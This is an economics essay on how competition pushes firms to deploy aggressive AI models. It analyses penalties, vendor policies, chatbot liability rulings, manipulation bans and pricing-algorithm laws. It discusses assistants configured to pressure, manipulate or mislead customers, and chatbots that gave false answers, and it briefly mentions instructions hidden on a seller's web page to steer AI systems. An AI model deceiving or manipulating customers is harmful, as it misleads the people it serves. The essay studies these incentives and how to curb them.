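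A breach in August 2025 shows how one firm's assistant can expose other firms. Attackers stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells for business websites, and used them to take data from Drift customers' accounts at the software company Salesforce. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organizations might be affected. Several victims were security companies, whose own defenses didn't help because they had given Drift permission to read the data. The breach resulted from stolen credentials rather than a bad decision by the assistant, but limiting the assistant's permissions would have limited the loss.

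None of this evidence establishes that competition causes firms to weaken their safeguards. A firm may skip review because it is short of staff, because it trusts the assistant too much or because mistakes are easy to correct. To separate these causes from competition, researchers would need to observe what similar firms let their assistants do, and how often they review the work, before and after a rival starts offering a faster, less supervised assistant. A one-time survey can't show such a change, and incident counts don't show whether a firm was trying to keep up with a rival.

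## Rules and commitments that change the payoffs

A deployer keeps an aggressive configuration as long as it is more profitable than a restrained one. Laws, court judgments and vendors' contracts can change how profitable aggression is. Promises can change what each firm expects its rivals to do, which is sometimes enough to make firms choose restraint.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the two broadband companies choosing between restraint and aggression face an expected penalty for aggression, equal to the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. The table shows what aggression then earns, in millions of dollars a month.

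| Expected penalty | Aggression earns, if rival is restrained | Aggression earns, if rival is aggressive | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 | both aggressive |
| 1 | 13 | 5 | both aggressive |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | one aggressive, one restrained |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | both restrained |

A penalty on aggression doesn't change what restraint earns, which is 10 against a restrained rival and 4 against an aggressive one. If the penalty is below 2, aggression remains dominant and the penalty only makes both firms poorer. If it is between 2 and 4, each firm does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so one is restrained and the other is aggressive. If it is above 4, restraint is dominant.

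Penalties in the middle range make law-abiding firms worse off, so those firms would justifiably complain about enforcement. With an expected penalty of 3, the restrained company earns 4, down from 6 before the law, while its rival breaks the law and earns 11.

The fine has to be much larger than $4 million if regulators catch few offenders. If they have a 50% chance of catching a month of aggression, the fine must exceed $8 million. At 10% it must exceed $40 million, and at 2% it must exceed $200 million.

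Detection may also depend on how the rival behaves. A restrained company has an incentive to report an aggressive competitor, but an aggressive one may stay quiet because it doesn't want investigators examining its own assistant. Suppose the expected penalty for aggression is 5 against a restrained rival and only 1 against an aggressive one. Against a restrained rival, aggression then earns 9 and restraint earns 10. Against an aggressive rival, aggression earns 5 and restraint earns 4. Each company does best by matching its rival, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game. Enforcement that relies on competitors' complaints can therefore sustain existing restraint, but it won't restore restraint once everyone has abandoned it.

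### Vendors' rules

A vendor can impose the same rule on thousands of deployers, including direct rivals. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, make its usage policies part of each business customer's contract. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behavior by impairing decisions | bans using its services to manipulate or deceive people |
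| Insurance claims, hiring, credit | a qualified person must review the AI's recommendation first | no automation of high-stakes actions without human review |
| Telling customers they are talking to an AI | required for every consumer-facing chatbot | no general requirement |
| Exceptions | tailored contracts for some government customers | case by case, for specific partners |
| Sanctions | warning, limits, suspension or termination | loss of access or other penalties |

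The two policies are similar on the points that matter most here. Anthropic goes further on disclosure, though OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* forbids users of its ChatGPT agent from concealing the role of AI. Anthropic also lets an insurer's assistant pay a claim or approve a treatment without human review where the law permits, but requires human review for a refusal. This rule seems to restrain only the insurer's side in claims disputes, because a hospital tool that drafts appeals makes no such decision.

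Neither policy forbids hard selling as such, and it is hard to tell a strong pitch from a manipulative one. OpenAI's training service, for instance, accepted El and Zou's sales task. Anthropic also prohibits seeding the sources AI systems use with content that misrepresents its origin. That rule covers a network of fake review sites, but perhaps not a camera seller that hides instructions on its own page.

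A vendor's main sanction is to cut off access, which is a weaker threat when the deployer can easily switch to another vendor. Suppose switching would cost a broadband company $10 million in lost business and new work. If the vendor catches 10% of violations, the expected penalty is only $1 million, and both companies stay aggressive. The vendor would have to catch more than 40% to make restraint the dominant strategy. The sanction doesn't apply to a deployer that runs an open model on its own computers.

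Vendors also compete for deployers, so a strict vendor could lose aggressive customers to a lax one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules have not steadily loosened, though. In 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to monitoring instead, but its latest revision adds detail on high-stakes uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* once limited the requirement for human review to consumer-facing uses. The current policy is stricter and applies it to anyone who uses Claude for the listed decisions about individuals. Competition could still weaken enforcement even if the written policies stay the same, and neither policy gives figures on how many deployers the company has warned or suspended.

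### Liability for what an assistant says

Courts can make a deployer pay when its assistant misleads a customer. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, although the airline's policy excluded applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in all.

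In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm went further and treated a chatbot's false answers as the conduct of the company that deployed it. The cosmetic treatment company's chatbot had told users that its two celebrity doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they weren't. According to the judgment, published by the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its source material contained no such claim. The court's main evidence of control was that the company had easily fixed the problem after a warning letter, by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. A deployer that can change its chatbot's configuration therefore has trouble denying responsibility for the chatbot's answers.

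DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as a possible move toward strict liability, which would make companies liable for their chatbots' statements even if they had taken care. That may overstate the Canadian decision, which rested on the airline's lack of care. The German company could still appeal. DLA Piper found no similar American decision by June 2026, but a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

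In a related case, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected Google's defense that users can check the answers themselves.

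The sums in these cases are far too small to change the broadband companies' choice. If an aggressive assistant brings in an extra $4 million a month and a wronged customer wins $800, it takes 5,000 successful claims a month to cancel the gain. Few customers would sue over an exit fee, and many would never learn that the assistant should have mentioned it. The German company owed only €260 for the warning letter, but it faces up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. An injunction like this is a serious threat, but it covers only statements the court has already prohibited, so a first offense still costs a company very little.

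### Bans on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The ban covers a technique only if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself. An assistant that pressures callers into a plan costing €5 more a month may well fall below the threshold for significant harm, even if the total across a million callers is large.

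The cap also limits how far a large fine can make up for weak detection. For a company with revenue of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. If aggression earns it an extra €4 million a month for a year, it gains €48 million, so even the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of paying exceeds about 69%.

General consumer law covers smaller harms because it usually prohibits misleading practices even when the harm isn't significant. The German chatbot case used such a law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. That case involved web pages, but the FTC could use the same law against an assistant that talks callers out of canceling. However, investigators choose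 a few large cases, so a smaller deployer may reasonably expect never to face one.

### Rules on pricing algorithms

California's *AB 325* took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is common if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data. A companion law created civil penalties and raised the maximum criminal penalties, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

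Two broadband companies that each enter the other's prices into the same vendor's model might meet California's definition of a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may therefore prohibit little that wasn't already illegal. The law doesn't seem to cover two assistants that separately learn to avoid a price war.

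New York has a stricter rule for rental housing, which bans software that recommends rents using data other than the landlord's own. RealPage challenged the ban on free speech grounds. According to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026), the state had agreed by January 2026 not to enforce it against RealPage and its customers until a court ruled on the company's request for an injunction.

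Other New York laws concern surveillance pricing, in which an algorithm uses personal data to charge different customers different prices. Since November 10, 2025, companies that do this have had to tell customers. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* notes that each violation can cost a company up to $1,000 and that the state needn't prove harm. In January 2026 the attorney general asked the grocery delivery company Instacart about reported price differences, according to Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026).

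The state legislature has since passed an outright ban, the One Fair Price Act. Violators face penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). In late November 2026 the act was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) reports that the city council passed a similar ban on November 12, that the mayor had said he would sign it, and that it takes effect a year later. New Jersey, Maryland and Connecticut have passed narrower bans, and the FTC proposed an enforcement policy on personalized pricing in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey’s Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries*.

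The city's penalty is up to $1,000 for each customer or transaction affected, which could deter companies even if the city rarely catches violations. Suppose personalized prices bring a company an extra $4 million a month from 100,000 customers, or $40 each. If the company expects to pay the full penalty for every affected customer once it is caught, a 4% chance of getting caught would cancel the gain.

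But a ban on personalized prices can also raise the average price. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives analyzed this in 1988, using a model with two sellers where some customers prefer one and some the other. Each seller either charges everyone the same price or sets a price for each customer. In one version, the sellers earn these amounts per customer in the market:

| | Rival charges one price | Rival personalizes |
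|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges one price** | $8, $8 | $2, $9 |
| **Seller personalizes** | $9, $2 | $4, $4 |

Each seller does better by personalizing prices, whatever the other does, because it can cut its price only for the customers it would otherwise lose. When both sellers do this, they compete harder for every customer, and the average price falls from $16 to $8. This equilibrium hurts both sellers, and a ban on personalized pricing would help them at their customers' expense. The result requires close competition and customers who differ in which seller they prefer. A company without close rivals would use the same data to charge more, so the case for a ban is stronger there.

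### Whether anyone can see a configuration

A firm can be penalized only if someone notices its aggressive configuration. Outsiders can test what an assistant tells customers. Three questions exposed the German company's chatbot, because it repeated its false claim to an ordinary user. Rare or targeted deception is harder to find. If an assistant misleads one caller in a hundred at random, a tester needs about 300 calls for a 95% chance of catching it. A tester who sounds young won't catch an assistant that misleads only elderly callers, however many calls they make.

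OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", which could discourage some independent researchers from examining systems built on its models.

An auditor with access to the deployer's systems can see more, but the pricing experiments showed that the prompt alone isn't enough. A useful audit would also record the model version, the data and memory the assistant receives, its permissions, and every change to them. The vendor already handles the prompts and answers of deployers that use its online service, so it could check them more cheaply than a regulator could, but those deployers are its paying customers.

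Who receives the information also matters. If the broadband companies published their pricing assistants' goals, it would help them keep prices up. Reporting the goals confidentially to a regulator avoids this. The New York City law takes a middle course by letting customers ask which personal data affected their price and how, and city authorities demand the data behind the price.

A general warning to customers does less, because a notice that every assistant carries wouldn't help a caller tell a candid assistant from a pushy one. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would have made AI systems display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. Governor Hochul vetoed it in November, saying it might violate free speech protections because it also covered artistic work, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).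 Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill.

### What AI developers have promised

Firms can also restrain themselves without any law. The most prominent recent promises are from AI developers about how fast they build models, but these promises give some idea of how rivals treat each other's restraint.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Its once unconditional commitment now depends on being ahead, when it has the least to lose by pausing. A promise to pause if rivals slowed down might give them a reason to do so, but the new position gives them none.

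In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. One firm moved first and its rival followed, but hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so the exchange doesn't show whether either company would match a larger one. The main benefit may come later if evaluators can tell each company quickly and credibly that the other is racing ahead, which would make conditional restraint easier to sustain.

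On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Because the companies signed together, none had to commit first, which could be enough to secure cooperation in a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still gain by breaking the commitments, unless the auditors' findings led customers, investors or governments to punish it for doing so. The accord also doesn't cover the deployers that use these companies' models.

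### Why rivals can't simply agree

The two broadband companies could sign a contract under which each pays $5 million for every month it runs an aggressive assistant. A company that did so while the other stayed restrained would then earn $9 million a month instead of $14 million, so both would stay restrained. They would need legal advice first, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

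Restraint can also keep prices high, and firms that wanted high prices could always describe their agreement as protection against ruinous competition. American courts therefore treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge most other agreements by their effects.

Safety concerns do not excuse every agreement between competitors. An American engineers' society once prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had a legitimate reason to discuss the technology, but they also used the talks to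 avoid competing on quality.

An agreement to disclose exit fees would have a better chance under antitrust law, since it helps customers compare offers. A joint promise by AI developers to train new models more slowly looks more like a restriction of output, so the coordination Amodei proposes might need a government's backing. Firms can lawfully ask legislators to bind them all, and each can independently adopt a policy. They can also share some information. American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such sharing would help the travel companies that depend on each other's security.

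### Matching the remedy to the game

In a coordination game, a temporary penalty may be enough to change companies' behavior permanently. A travel company that added safeguards when its rival did not raised its own expected loss by 3, so a fine of more than 3 for lacking safeguards would make both companies add them. The government could then abolish the fine, because neither company would gain by dropping its safeguards. The broadband companies' fine would have to stay, because without it each company could again gain 4 by turning aggressive.

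| Problem | What could be enough | What would fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Partners neglect security, but neither gains business by it | a vendor's default, a credible assurance or a temporary fine | a promise nobody can check |
| Firms win customers by pressure or manipulation | a lasting penalty, or repeated play with quick detection | a one-time pledge |
| Sellers hide fees from unaware customers | a rule that every advertised price must include the fee | one honest seller's advertising |
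| Assistants keep prices high | competition law and fewer ways to monitor or punish price cuts | restraint agreed among the firms |
| Firms automate too much because others bear the lost demand | a tax on automation | vendor policies or liability for false statements |
| Firms share a model's mistakes | independent data or a second source of judgment | a penalty for aggression, since nobody is aggressive |

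In a lasting rivalry, even a penalty too small to matter in a single round can help. When the broadband companies took a year to notice aggression, restraint narrowly failed, because their monthly discount factor was 0.942 and they needed 0.944. With an expected penalty of 1 for each month of aggression, the requirement becomes

δ ≥ ((4 − 1)/8)^(1/12) ≈ 0.92,

and the same two firms can sustain restraint. The penalty takes away only a quarter of the monthly gain from cheating, and the fear of retaliation does the rest.
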